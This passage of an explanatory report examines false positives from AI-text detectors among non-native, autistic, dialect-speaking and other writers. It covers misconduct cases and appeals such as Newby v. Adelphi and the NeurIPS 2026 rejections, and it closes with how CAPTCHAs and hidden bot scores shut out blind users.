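If learners' English causes false flags, a native-speaking editor might prevent them. In *Style as a Confound*, Hyeonchu Park, Gahye Jeong and Bugeun Kim tested this with 135,389 documents by non-native writers, each in two versions, one submitted to an editing company and one returned by a professional editor. Both versions had the same author and content, so any change in a detector's result came from the editing. Most of the documents (104,752) dated from 2018 to 2022, and the team treated every flag on those as an error.

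They ran 13 public detectors, whose false positive rates on the authors' versions ranged from 0% to 100%. These seven cover the range:

| Detector | Authors' versions flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

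Editing more than halved MAGE's false positives but raised Fast-DetectGPT's by a quarter. Heavier editing had larger effects. MAGE's average score fell by 0.03 on the least edited fifth of documents and by 0.21 on the most edited fifth.

Differences in the kind of revision may explain why false flags rose for Fast-DetectGPT but fell when Liang and colleagues made essays sound more native. In their study, ChatGPT swapped common words for less common ones, which made the essays harder to predict. Editors correct mistakes and awkward phrases, and because mistakes are harder for a language model to predict, correcting them can make a text more predictable. A learner's small vocabulary would then raise the risk of a flag from a predictability-based detector, while the learner's errors would lower it.

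The study included no documents by native speakers, so it can't show whether these detectors flag non-native writers more than others. The highest rates also depend on the cutoff. Park and colleagues rescaled every detector's scores to run from 0 to 1 and used a cutoff of 0.5 for all of them, so a detector that flagged every document may need a different cutoff. The team tested no commercial detectors. Jeong works for Wordvice, the editing company.

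### Autistic writers

Some autistic students and academics have said that readers and software mistake their writing for AI output, often because it is formal or formulaic. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, looked for this effect in about 60,000 Reddit posts. They compared posts from 13 autism forums with posts from 12 general forums that had a similar style, such as long personal stories and requests for advice. They used one detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text.

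The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts from the autism forums were shorter on average, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on about 33,000 posts, all cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%. Both differences were statistically significant.

The difference is about 4 or 5 extra flags per 1,000 posts, and its cause is unclear. Perplexity and variation in sentence length were slightly higher in the autism forums, which should make flags less likely. The group labels are also uncertain, because some people who post in autism forums are relatives of autistic people, and some who post in general forums are autistic. Random mislabelling usually makes a real gap look smaller. But the forums also differ in subject matter, which could produce a gap even if autistic people's writing style played no part. Some posts date from as late as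 2024, so a few may contain AI text.

Genre seems to affect this detector's results much more than autism does. In Park and colleagues' test, a detector from the same OpenAI release (RoBERTa in the table above) flagged 93% of the manuscripts. It is unsuitable for judging students today, and the result is weak evidence about whether Pangram or GPTZero treats autistic writers differently.

### Dialect, age and schooling

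*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) covers more groups than any of these studies. Its three authors all work at Superhuman, the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly. They collected human texts from 41 subgroups and ran four free detectors on them at default thresholds. They report the share of human texts that each detector classified as human, and subtracting that share from 100% gives the false positive rate.

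| Human texts | Desklib | E5-small | RADAR | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 23% | 80% | 37% | 83% |
| Essays by other students | 15% | 76% | 35% | 77% |
| Essays by Black students | 13% | 71% | 34% | 79% |
| Essays by white students | 14% | 79% | 35% | 83% |
| Blog posts by teenagers | 8% | 45% | 69% | 5% |
| Blog posts by people in their forties | 20% | 72% | 74% | 4% |
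| Short texts in Singaporean English | 74% | 65% | 75% | 2% |
| Short texts in African American English | 80% | 29% | 48% | 2% |
| Short texts in Standard American English | 65% | 3% | 28% | 1% |

All four detectors flagged English learners more often than other students, by 2 to 8 percentage points. Desklib's gap was the largest, although Stowe and colleagues found almost no gap for the same detector. The two studies used different samples and thresholds, which may explain why their results differ.

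The dialect gaps are much larger. Three of the detectors flagged African American English far more often than Standard American English, and E5-small did so almost ten times as often. Basu and colleagues also tested pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one in young people's slang and one in formal English. Desklib flagged 88% of the slang versions and 59% of the formal ones, while E5-small flagged 96% and 45%. The detectors may have flagged slang more often because they saw little of it in training.

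These texts are mostly tweets, text messages and single sentences, far too short for most detectors. Desklib had a 65% error rate on Standard American English, so it is useless for such texts, whoever wrote them. ZipPy, which scores a text by how well it compresses, flagged almost none of the short texts and about four in five essays, so it was probably responding to length. Detectors remain largely untested on longer texts in dialect, such as an essay that uses African American English throughout.

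The results for age and grade are less consistent. Three of the detectors flagged bloggers in their forties more often than teenage bloggers. Among students, however, Desklib flagged 11% of essays by eighth-graders and 7% of those by twelfth-graders, and RADAR flagged 43% and 27% respectively.

### Race and the survey of teenagers

The best-known US figures on race come from *The Dawn of the AI Era* (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,045 Americans aged 13 to 18 for the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Among the 771 whose teachers had set some rule on AI use, 20% of Black teenagers said a teacher had wrongly flagged their schoolwork as AI-generated, compared with 10% of Latino and 7% of white teenagers. Another 23% of Latino teenagers were not sure whether this had happened to them.

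Madden and colleagues suggest that detection software, and the way teachers use it, may be worsening racial disparities in school discipline. The free detectors researchers have tested do not show the bias this would require. In the *BAID* results above, all four flagged Black students' essays slightly less often than white students' essays. Stowe and colleagues found that race had little influence overall and that its direction varied between detectors. Some smaller groups were exceptions. Among English learners, detectors flagged non-white students more often than white students, and boys more often than girls. In *BAID*, all four detectors flagged American Indian and Alaska Native students more often than white students. Desklib's rates were 35% and 14%, respectively, but the sample had only 184 essays by American Indian and Alaska Native students.

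Stowe and colleagues also found that most detectors flagged essays by better-off students more often than essays by poorer ones, so the errors don't always fall mostly on disadvantaged groups.

The groups differ by a large and statistically significant margin in how often teenagers say a teacher wrongly accused them. The survey can't show how many of the accusations were false, because students who did use AI may deny it in a survey too. It also can't show that software was responsible. About 70% of the accused teenagers said a detector had checked their work, but 27% said none had, so some accusations were probably based only on a teacher's suspicion.

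Teachers may check Black students' work more often, or be quicker to believe a flag on it. Differences in AI use could also lead to more accusations against Black students, both true and false. Among teenagers who had used AI, 59% of Black and 47% of white respondents had used it for homework help. The commercial detectors that schools buy may also have a racial bias that the free ones lack. The survey fits all of these explanations. Testing whether teachers treat Black students' work differently would require school records of whose work they checked and what they did with the results.

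The survey is also more than two years old. In 2024, 40% of teenagers said they had ever used AI for school assignments. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70% use it for schoolwork, so the frequency of accusations has probably changed too.

### Formal writing and other languages

Whether writers are flagged can depend as much on what they have to write as on who they are. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) argues that strict instructions, editorial rules and website templates make human writing more like machine writing. To isolate the effect of instructions, Kirichenko had four language models write Russian texts on 45 tasks. Some prompts gave neutral specifications, and others asked the model to avoid typical signs of AI writing. Asking the models to avoid these signs lowered the scores from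 three of the four scoring methods and raised those from the fourth, although a machine had written every text.

That experiment varied the instructions only for machines, so it doesn't measure how much a strict brief raises a person's risk. Kirichenko also reviewed 73 studies and found no false positive rates that covered both formal and translated Russian prose. For Kazakh, the tests described earlier found false positive rates from about 1% to 81%, depending on which free detector was used. A Russian translator or a Kazakh student therefore has little basis for judging what a flag means.

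Differences in flag rates between academic subjects seem to reflect AI use more than writing style. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 27% of theology abstracts from 2023–25 but only 2% of chemistry abstracts. If theologians' style were the cause, Pangram should also have flagged theology abstracts from 2013–15. It flagged none of the 74 sampled, so the true rate for those older abstracts is plausibly no higher than 4%. Either theologians have used more AI than chemists in recent years, or their style has changed a great deal in a decade.

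### Current commercial detectors

The gap for English learners is well established for the detectors of early 2023 and for several free ones still available to download. Turnitin's own study found a gap on texts too short for its product to accept. Outsiders have barely tested the current versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin on second-language writers. Karr and colleagues state that they did not evaluate groups of multilingual writers, and the studies by Park, Stowe and Basu used only publicly available detectors. Chambers and Kelley also used only publicly available detectors, so there is no comparable evidence on how these products treat autistic writers.

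Pangram blames the early bias on detectors that rely on perplexity and burstiness, which is a reasonable explanation for the 2023 results. GPTZero still uses both measures, so it is an obvious candidate for retesting.

Such a test would have to be large, although smaller tests can still rule out large gaps. If a good detector wrongly flags 0.1% of native writers' essays and 0.2% of learners' essays, a test would need about 23,500 essays from each group to detect that difference reliably (with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level).

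Language learners who polish their writing with AI to avoid sounding foreign may now be much more likely to be flagged than those who don't, whereas in 2023 ChatGPT's rewording made flags less likely. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses a later study of letters to a journal, in which detectors classified 97% to 100% of the unpolished letters as human but flagged 75% to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them. Du and Koga warn that the study treated authors at American institutions as native speakers, which many are not, so its comparison between language groups is unreliable, but the effect of polishing doesn't depend on those labels.

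## What happens to people who are wrongly accused of using AI?

An accusation usually starts with a detector's score or a reader's suspicion and can lead to a hearing, a penalty and an appeal. Court papers, ombudsman decisions and one conference's published figures document many of the resulting losses. Proof of innocence is much rarer, because courts and ombudsmen usually consider whether the institution acted fairly and seldom decide who wrote the text.

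### Newby v. Adelphi University

*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York court ruling, is the fullest public record of a disputed AI-detection flag. Orion Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi University in August 2024 and joined Bridges, its support programme for students with autism and related conditions. On 7 November he submitted a world history essay he had worked on with a Bridges tutor, and ten days later the professor gave it a zero.

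Newby and the professor met on 20 November. The professor reported that Newby denied using AI to write the essay but said he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant. According to Newsday, Newby maintains that he mentioned grammar help from a tutor, not from Grammarly. The professor filed a misconduct report the same day, saying that Turnitin had scored the essay as 100% AI-generated and that it did not sound like Newby. The report recommended only a three-hour course on academic integrity.

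Newby replied with results from two other detectors, ZeroGPT and Grammarly's, which his parents had run on the essay. Both gave a 0% chance that AI had written it. On 3 December the university's academic integrity officer nevertheless notified him that he was responsible. He had 30 days to attend a plagiarism workshop, or the university would block his course registration.

The professor, apparently surprised, then emailed Newby. He had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, but its system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they objected again. Newby appealed the next day, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later.

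The formal penalty was light, but a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. Newby's mother told Newsday that this risk left the family "no choice" but to sue, and that they spent six figures on legal costs. Newby told CBS News (*Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*) that he had felt as if his life was over and had not wanted people to know him as a plagiarist.

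On 28 January 2026, more than 14 months after the misconduct report, Justice Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear it from Newby's record. Marber gave four reasons:

- The professor's email undermined the accusation on which the finding rested.
- Adelphi had not given Newby the chance to consult an adviser of his choice, which its code of conduct promised.
- The integrity officer had not considered the two contrary detector results.
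- The same officer had made the decision and heard the appeal, so the appeal was not a meaningful one.

The court did not find that Turnitin's detector is unreliable or that Newby wrote the essay unaided. CBS News reported that the court had found he did not use AI, but the ruling contains no such finding. The court also denied every request it did not specifically address, including one for Adelphi to refund tuition, fees and related costs.

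Adelphi had to weigh the two results that contradicted Turnitin's, but they did not settle who wrote the essay. Suppose a detector labels half of all AI essays "human". Even if it labels every human essay correctly, a "human" verdict only halves the odds that AI wrote the essay. How much two such verdicts should count against a Turnitin score depends on the error rates of all three tools, which the ruling does not cover.

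### An expulsion that the courts upheld

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics, for allegedly using AI on an August 2024 exam. Yang, who wrote the exam's essays remotely while travelling in Morocco, denies using AI. Gizmodo's *Minnesota Grad Student Expelled for Allegedly Using AI Is Suing School* reports that he lost his student visa because of the expulsion.

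According to the law firm Steptoe, the case against Yang rested on faculty judgement that his answers did not match his earlier style and contained ideas the class had not covered. GPTZero had also flagged the exam, according to the *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) from GradPilot, a company that sells help with student essays. The professors also pointed to a homework assignment from a year earlier. TechSpot reports that it contained a stray instruction to rewrite the text more casually, as a foreign student would, with "no ai". Yang said he had used AI only to check his English, and the university gave him a warning.

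Yang sued in federal court, seeking $575,000 in damages, and in state court. The federal court dismissed the case in October 2025. According to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, the court found the university's process fair because Yang had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on 2 February 2026, finding that substantial evidence supported the university's decision.

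Under that standard, a court decides whether the university had good enough evidence for its decision. It can uphold an expulsion without being sure that the student cheated, just as Marber could annul a finding without being sure that Newby was innocent. Yang's case shows how much an accusation can harm a student, but the record doesn't establish that it was a false positive.

GradPilot lists six American lawsuits over accusations of AI use. A student won one, schools won two, and three were pending in mid-2026. One pending case concerns a French executive MBA student whom Yale suspended after GPTZero flagged a final exam. The list leaves out students who were cleared internally and those who could not afford a lawyer, so the share of students who win in court poorly measures how many accusations are false.

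### Complaints in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales can take a dispute to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education, without suing. In July 2025 the OIA published summaries of six complaints that involved AI, without naming the students or universities.

The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes the case of an international student whose assignment Turnitin had flagged. In an oral examination, the student said they had looked up synonyms on Google because English was not their first language. The university treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA read the transcript and found no such admission. The university had also failed to ask for the student's notes and drafts, which its own procedures required, and had not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native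 speakers.

The student had to retake the module and write an essay on academic integrity, and the university lowered their overall degree mark by 10%. Under the usual British classification, that would take a student with a mark of 65 from an upper second to a lower second. The penalties also covered a separate finding that the student had colluded with another person, a finding that the OIA considered reasonable, so it upheld the complaint only in part. It told the university to reconsider the allegations.

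In *Catching the wrong students*, a commentary on these decisions, Aformeziem (2026) says that a substantial body of research shows Turnitin's detector may be less reliable for non-native speakers. That overstates the evidence, most of which comes from other detectors. Turnitin's own study found no significant gap on longer texts. The OIA did not need to decide that the detector was biased to criticise the university for failing to consider whether it might be.

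In a second case, the OIA fully upheld the complaint of an international student who received a zero after a Turnitin flag and a viva. The university had not shown the student its evidence beforehand. The student said they had forgotten some of the work because so much time had passed since they submitted it. They had used Grammarly and believed the rules allowed it for non-native speakers. If Grammarly supplied some of the wording, the flag may have been technically correct even though the student acted in good faith.

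Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025) describes a third case, which offers the strongest evidence of a false accusation. An autistic student received a zero and argued that the detector was biased against their writing style. It had also flagged an earlier essay, but the university had later accepted that the student wrote that essay without AI. The OIA found that the university had not properly considered the student's evidence, including their essay plans. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

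In another of the six cases, an MBA student complained that a detector showed their dissertation feedback to be partly AI-generated. The university replied that such tools "did not provide conclusive and reliable results", and the OIA agreed that the marker's account deserved more weight.

The OIA's *Casework Note*, published with the summaries, says that the burden of proving misconduct is on the university, not the student. It also says that complaints about AI remain few, while universities report rising numbers of internal cases. Students with light penalties may not bother to complain, so the published cases probably over-represent heavy penalties.

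### The NeurIPS position papers

In 2026, the NeurIPS position paper track allowed AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes to the main text", and authors had to declare how they had used it. According to NeurIPS (2026), the track's chairs ran the detector Pangram on all 969 submissions, rejected 178 (18.4%) without ordinary appeal, and asked authors to prove substantial human involvement in another 123 (12.7%).

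Pangram divides a paper into windows, by default about 250 to 350 words long, and flags each window that it rates more than 75% likely to contain AI text. A paper's score is the percentage of its text in flagged windows. A paper can therefore score 100%, with every window flagged, even if AI did not write every sentence. On the first run, 273 papers scored 100%.

The chairs first checked whether Pangram flags this kind of writing even when humans wrote it. They ran it on 159 papers accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT, by FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble many position papers. None scored 50% or higher. By the rule for zero counts given earlier, the true rate of such scores among these kinds of papers is plausibly no higher than 1.9%, which would be about 18 papers out of 969. Most of the rejected papers also had to score far above 50%. *Large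 Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) also reports one false flag in 5,000 abstracts. So it is unlikely that many of the 178 papers were written entirely without AI.

The chairs also worried that a long window might be flagged because of a few AI-edited sentences, so they repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. (It is a coincidence that the chairs asked 12.7% of submissions for evidence. Those papers scored between 80% and 90%.)

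Part of this fall came from weaker detection. The chairs had ChatGPT write ten position papers. All ten scored 100% with the default windows, but only seven scored at least 90% with the shorter ones. If all the papers in the original 42.7% had been like those ten, about 30% of submissions should still have scored at least 90%. Even if the shorter windows catch only 35% of such papers, the lowest share a sample of ten plausibly allows, the figure would be about 15%. The actual figure was 12.7%, which suggests that many of the high-scoring papers mixed human and AI text, although ten papers by one model are weak evidence.

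The chairs decided to use the shorter windows, with these thresholds:

| Pangram score | Further condition | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or had another paper rejected | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
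| 80% to 90% | None | Evidence required | 123 |

Whether the chairs rejected papers that complied with the rule depends mostly on how Pangram treats permitted editing. The chairs had GPT-5.5 edit ten 100-word passages from FAccT papers in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages with permitted edits, such as proofreading or light copy-editing, but with only ten passages, the true flag rate for any one kind of edit could still be as high as 26%. Karr and colleagues found that a slightly earlier version of Pangram flagged 64% of old abstracts after Gemini had improved the prose. The chairs classed heavy line-editing and translation as borderline, so an author who wrote a paper in Chinese and had a model translate it could have had a high score without clearly breaking the rule.

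The chairs' case for acting anyway is about who should do the checking. A reader can't tell whether someone who submits AI-written prose verified every line or none, so reviewers have to check it themselves. The chairs consider it inappropriate to make the research community do the work of drawing finer distinctions, and say that authors who use AI extensively should keep records. This puts the burden of proof on the author, whereas the OIA puts it on the institution. The stakes are higher for an expelled student, who may lose a degree, than for a rejected author, who can submit the paper elsewhere.

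Authors have several grounds for objecting to the procedure, even if Pangram is as accurate as the chairs believe. The 123 who could appeal had to supply a version history with one checkpoint before any AI edits and another just after the largest ones. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance. Under the policy, authors had been asked to declare their AI use, but not to keep such a history. Someone who drafted offline and overwrote each version might have nothing to send, although the chairs said they would consider "well-motivated equivalents". There was no ordinary appeal for the other 178 papers.

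The rule in the third row of the table especially harms an author whom Pangram misjudges. Suppose a paper written without any AI scores 60%. The chairs reject it if its author truthfully declares no AI use, but send it to review if the author falsely declares some. About 600 papers scored at least 50% with the shorter windows, and roughly half of them faced no action, so under these rules their authors must have declared some AI use.

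In the second row, an author's other rejected papers count as extra evidence. As the arithmetic on repeated checks showed, a second flag adds little if the detector tends to misread that author's style. A second flag is better evidence if the author habitually has AI write papers, but no one can tell from the score alone which kind of author they are dealing with.

Enforcement was probably also uneven. In the study of 5,000 abstracts, Pangram labelled between 27% and 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the field, and the miss rate varied strongly with the version of the language model. Two authors who broke the rule in the same way could therefore have been treated differently.

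The number of wrongful rejections is unknown. The chairs published their account before the appeals deadline of 15 June, so it contains no outcomes. Even a full set of appeal results would not cover the 178 papers that had no ordinary appeal.

Another large machine-learning conference, ICML, avoided general detectors that year when it enforced a ban on AI use by reviewers. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), it found 795 reviews that broke the ban, all by people who had agreed not to use language models, and a person checked every flag. ICML then rejected 497 submissions tied to those reviewers, which also penalized any co-authors who had broken no rule.

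### Accusations by clients, editors and teachers

Freelance writers usually have no appeal process. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes how Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent writing samples to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged them. McGraw says she wrote every word and believes she lost the job of writing a full book proposal because of the flags. The client confirmed the screening but told NPR that she chose another writer based on experience and fit. McGraw was paid for the samples and didn't pursue the matter. The accusation is well documented, but her authorship and the reason she lost the work can't be independently verified.

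In late 2022, the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her own 2019 book, and one detector labeled one of them machine-written with 98.7% confidence. The book's publication date shows that the detector was wrong, but people accused over unpublished writing have no such date to point to.

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warns that an author can lose a publishing contract and their reputation because of a false positive. NPR doesn't report how often this has happened. Editors do have reason to be suspicious. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when he had to close submissions for a time. Clarke doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors and thinks editors should reject a suspect story without accusing its author. This protects the writer's reputation,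 but a wrongly suspected writer may never learn why the story was rejected.

Many accusations depend partly or wholly on a person's own sense of how the writing sounds. Newby's professor and Yang's both cited a mismatch with the student's usual voice, and in the survey of teenagers described earlier, 27% of those accused said no detector had checked their work. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that frequent em dashes, lists of three and the word "delve" can all make a detector more likely to label text as AI. People write this way too, so a reader who treats one such habit as proof will wrongly accuse some of them.

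Pangram says its detector outperforms human experts at spotting AI text, a claim it has an obvious interest in making. A comparison with experts is also weak evidence of how often an ordinary teacher or client is wrong. Pangram also says that in its experience AI prose relies on clichéd metaphors, though many people expect it to use sophisticated vocabulary. A teacher who expects this might suspect a student simply for having a large vocabulary.

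Some improvised tests for AI use are worse than guessing from the writing style. GradPilot describes a pending lawsuit in which a University of Michigan student alleges that an instructor gave the student's outline to an AI and treated the resemblance between its output and the student's essay as proof of AI use. Two texts written from the same outline will share their main points whoever wrote them, so the resemblance is weak evidence at best.

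### Writing to avoid suspicion

McGraw told NPR that she now avoids certain words and constructions, has given up the em dash she had used for decades, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope that the inconsistency will look human. This is one writer's account and doesn't show how common such habits are.

These edits also make the prose worse, and it is unclear whether they work. An odd comma makes a text slightly harder to predict, which should help a little against a detector based on perplexity. But Callison-Burch says that detectors weigh patterns across a whole piece, so removing one punctuation mark may change very little.

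Keeping drafts has worked better. GradPilot reports that William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis, cleared his name with the edit history of a Google document after GPTZero flagged him in 2023. The OIA advises universities to ask for notes and drafts, and the NeurIPS chairs expect audit trails to become standard. Some writers may also record their screens while they work, which gives up more privacy and still can't show whether they were copying from a second device.

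Running honest work through an AI rewriting tool to make it look more human is riskier. The tool replaces some of the writer's words with its own, which may break a rule that the original text followed. The new version may also be flagged as AI-written. This happened to most of Karr and colleagues' old abstracts when Gemini rewrote them, even though the prompt asked for human-like prose. Tools built to evade detectors may do better, but a student who uses one on their own essay can no longer truthfully say they didn't use AI.

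## Whom do CAPTCHAs and bot filters shut out?

Websites that mistake a person for a bot usually turn them away without the hearing or appeal that a student accused of using AI can expect. CAPTCHA puzzles mainly shut out people with disabilities, especially blind people. Hidden bot filters can turn away anyone whose network, browser or way of navigating looks unusual. The best-documented case is people whose internet provider puts hundreds of customers behind one IP address.

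### Puzzles and hidden scores

A puzzle CAPTCHA gives the visitor a task and checks the answer. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues inspected 200 of the most popular websites. They found Google's reCAPTCHA on 68, sliding puzzle pieces on 14, distorted text on 14 and small games on 9. Another 12 sites had CAPTCHA code in their pages but showed no test.

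A bot score needs no task, because it relies on signals such as the visitor's network address and browser. Version 2 of reCAPTCHA, which Google introduced in 2014, combines the two designs:

1. The visitor ticks a box labelled "I'm not a robot".
2. The browser sends Google data about the visit. According to W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the web's main standards body, these include clicks, mouse movements, keyboard use, the browser's language and plugins, and Google's cookies from the past six months.
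3. If the data look human enough, Google approves the visitor at once.
4. If not, the visitor has to solve an image puzzle.

Version 3 of reCAPTCHA, from 2018, gives the website a score instead of showing the visitor a box or puzzle, and the website decides how to use it. Google advises sites to respond to a doubtful score with a second check, such as two-factor authentication, or to send the visitor's post to a moderator. But a site can also block the visitor or fall back on an image puzzle, as the Luxembourg government's accessibility portal points out in *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025).

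Someone who fails a puzzle knows it, usually gets another one, and can tell the site's owner which task they couldn't do, but a visitor with a poor hidden score may see only an error page or a puzzle that other visitors never get. W3C describes people who asked reCAPTCHA for an audio puzzle and instead got the message "your computer or network may be sending automated queries". The message doesn't identify the signal that caused the refusal, so the visitor can't correct it.

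Rejected visitors also have no clear place to complain, because one company computes the score and another chooses the threshold and the penalty. With reCAPTCHA version 3, the site's owner receives the score and may not know why it was low. Visitors don't know what evidence would help them, whereas a student accused of using AI can at least produce drafts.

### Blind people and audio puzzles

Websites normally attach text descriptions to images so that screen readers can read them aloud to blind people. A CAPTCHA can't do this, because a bot could read the description too. Sites therefore offer a recording of letters or digits, distorted and mixed with noise to foil speech recognition.

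An audio CAPTCHA doesn't help someone who is deaf and blind, and it often requires the listener to know English. W3C also lists people with dyslexia, who may struggle with distorted text, and people with dyscalculia, who may struggle with the simple sums that some sites use instead. A test that users are expected to fail several times can be a barrier for someone with an anxiety disorder.

Bigham and Cavender (2009), in *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use*, tested ten types of audio puzzle from major websites on 89 blind and 73 sighted people. Blind participants solved 43% on the first try and took an average of 51 seconds per puzzle. Sighted participants solved 39% of the audio puzzles but nearly 80% of visual ones, which took them about 10 seconds each.

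Second and third attempts rarely helped, although 81% of people would have gotten through within three tries if each try had an independent 43% chance of success. As with essay detectors, the errors fell repeatedly on the same cases. *jCaptcha Accessible human validation* (2014) describes an extreme example, in which none of 15 blind students could pass the audio test on their own high school course's website.

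Much of the difficulty blind users had with audio CAPTCHAs came from the controls. After pressing play, they had to move to the answer box while the recording was running, and the screen reader talked over it. Bigham and Cavender added keyboard shortcuts that controlled playback from inside the answer box and left the recordings unchanged. First-try success rose from 43% to 69%.

In *Blind and Human* (2020), Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues changed the recordings used in audio CAPTCHAs. Sixty-seven blind or visually impaired people tested four new designs, which the researchers compared with an imitation of the standard audio puzzle.

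| Audio puzzle | Task | Solved correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Type the characters | 42.9% | 53.6 s |
| Pauses | Type the characters, with two-second gaps between them | 76.2% | 35.4 s |
| Categories | Count the sounds of one kind, such as birdsong | 70.3% | 31.1 s |
| Character | Count how often one character occurs | 86.9% | 32.7 s |
| Math | Add and subtract single digits | 89.2% | 31.7 s |

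The figure for the standard puzzle comes from only three recordings, and participants solved one of them just 17% of the time. Three other recordings might have given a noticeably different rate. However, the figure matches what Bigham and Cavender found 11 years earlier with puzzles from real websites.

The pauses helped people mainly by keeping the screen reader from drowning out the next character, but they also helped software. Google's speech recognition transcribed six of the nine recordings with pauses and none of the three standard ones. This is a weak reason to keep the standard design, because by 2017 an automated attack could solve Google's audio puzzles 85% of the time, about twice the success rate of blind people in these two studies.

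Both studies predate many of the tests now in use, but the complaint has persisted. In a survey of screen-reader users that closed in January 2024, WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, found that CAPTCHAs were "by far the most problematic barrier" respondents reported. WebAIM's respondents are volunteers, and it cautions in *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) that such a sample may not represent all screen-reader users.

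Some public websites also still use image puzzles. In September 2025, accessibilite.public.lu scanned 821 public websites in Luxembourg and found a CAPTCHA on 101 of them. Of these, 98 used reCAPTCHA, including 53 with the image challenge version. Most of the 101 sites belonged to municipalities and public institutions, and only six belonged to central government.

The scan counted tests but didn't measure how many people they turned away. Many visitors to those 53 sites would have passed on the checkbox alone, and some who didn't could have used the audio puzzle. The scan could recognise only 13 CAPTCHA products, and the auditors found other inaccessible tests by hand, so 101 is a minimum. Sites often put these tests on contact and registration forms, where a visitor who fails can't ask for help or open an account.

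A site can follow the accessibility rules and still shut blind people out. W3C's guidelines permit a visual CAPTCHA if the site also offers one that uses another sense. The Luxembourg portal expected the 2026 update of the European standard for public websites to ban memory and calculation tests without an alternative or assistance. It expected the update to keep allowing object-recognition images with a non-visual alternative. An audio puzzle that blind people fail more than half the time could meet the requirement for a non-visual alternative.

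According to accessibilite.public.lu, some blind people get past CAPTCHAs by giving the puzzle to a language model, which solves it with a high success rate.

### How other people fare

Searles and colleagues also ran the broadest comparison of puzzle types, in which 1,400 paid online workers solved 14,000 CAPTCHAs. The ranges below cover different difficulty settings and experimental conditions.

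| Test | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 s | 71–85% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 s | 50–84% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 s | 81% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 s | 71–81% |
| Arkose games | 18–42 s | not available |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 s | not available |

"Accuracy" means different things in different rows. For distorted text, it is how often people who saw the same image agreed on the answer, and the lowest figure rises from 50% to 73% if capitalization is ignored. For the checkbox, it is the share of people Google approved without an image puzzle. The remaining 15% to 29% made no mistake, but Google gave them a puzzle because of a hidden score.

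A second study, *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023), measured that doubt among people who were almost certainly real. The researchers added reCAPTCHA version 2 to the account forms of a computing school at the University of California, Irvine, for 13 months. Visitors had to log in to the university's private network before they could reach the forms. More than 3,600 people took part without knowing about the study.

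Google's records for the site list 9,538 sessions. Visitors passed with the checkbox alone in 7,629 of them. In the other 1,909 (20%), the hidden score flagged a real person as a possible bot. Nearly all of those visitors then solved an image puzzle, some after a failed attempt. In total, 19 sessions (0.2%) ended in failure, though in a few of those the visitor may have reloaded the page.

The hidden score therefore had a false positive rate of 20%, counting every human who was given extra work, while the whole system had a rate of at most 0.2%, counting only humans who were refused. Almost everyone the score misjudged got through by solving the puzzle. A visitor who can't see the puzzle can't get through that way, so for them the 20% rate may matter more than the 0.2% rate.

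The conditions were also nearly ideal. The site used reCAPTCHA's easiest setting, most of the university's students were aged 18 to 24, and they had a strong reason to persist because they needed the account for their courses. The study doesn't report results for disabled students separately.

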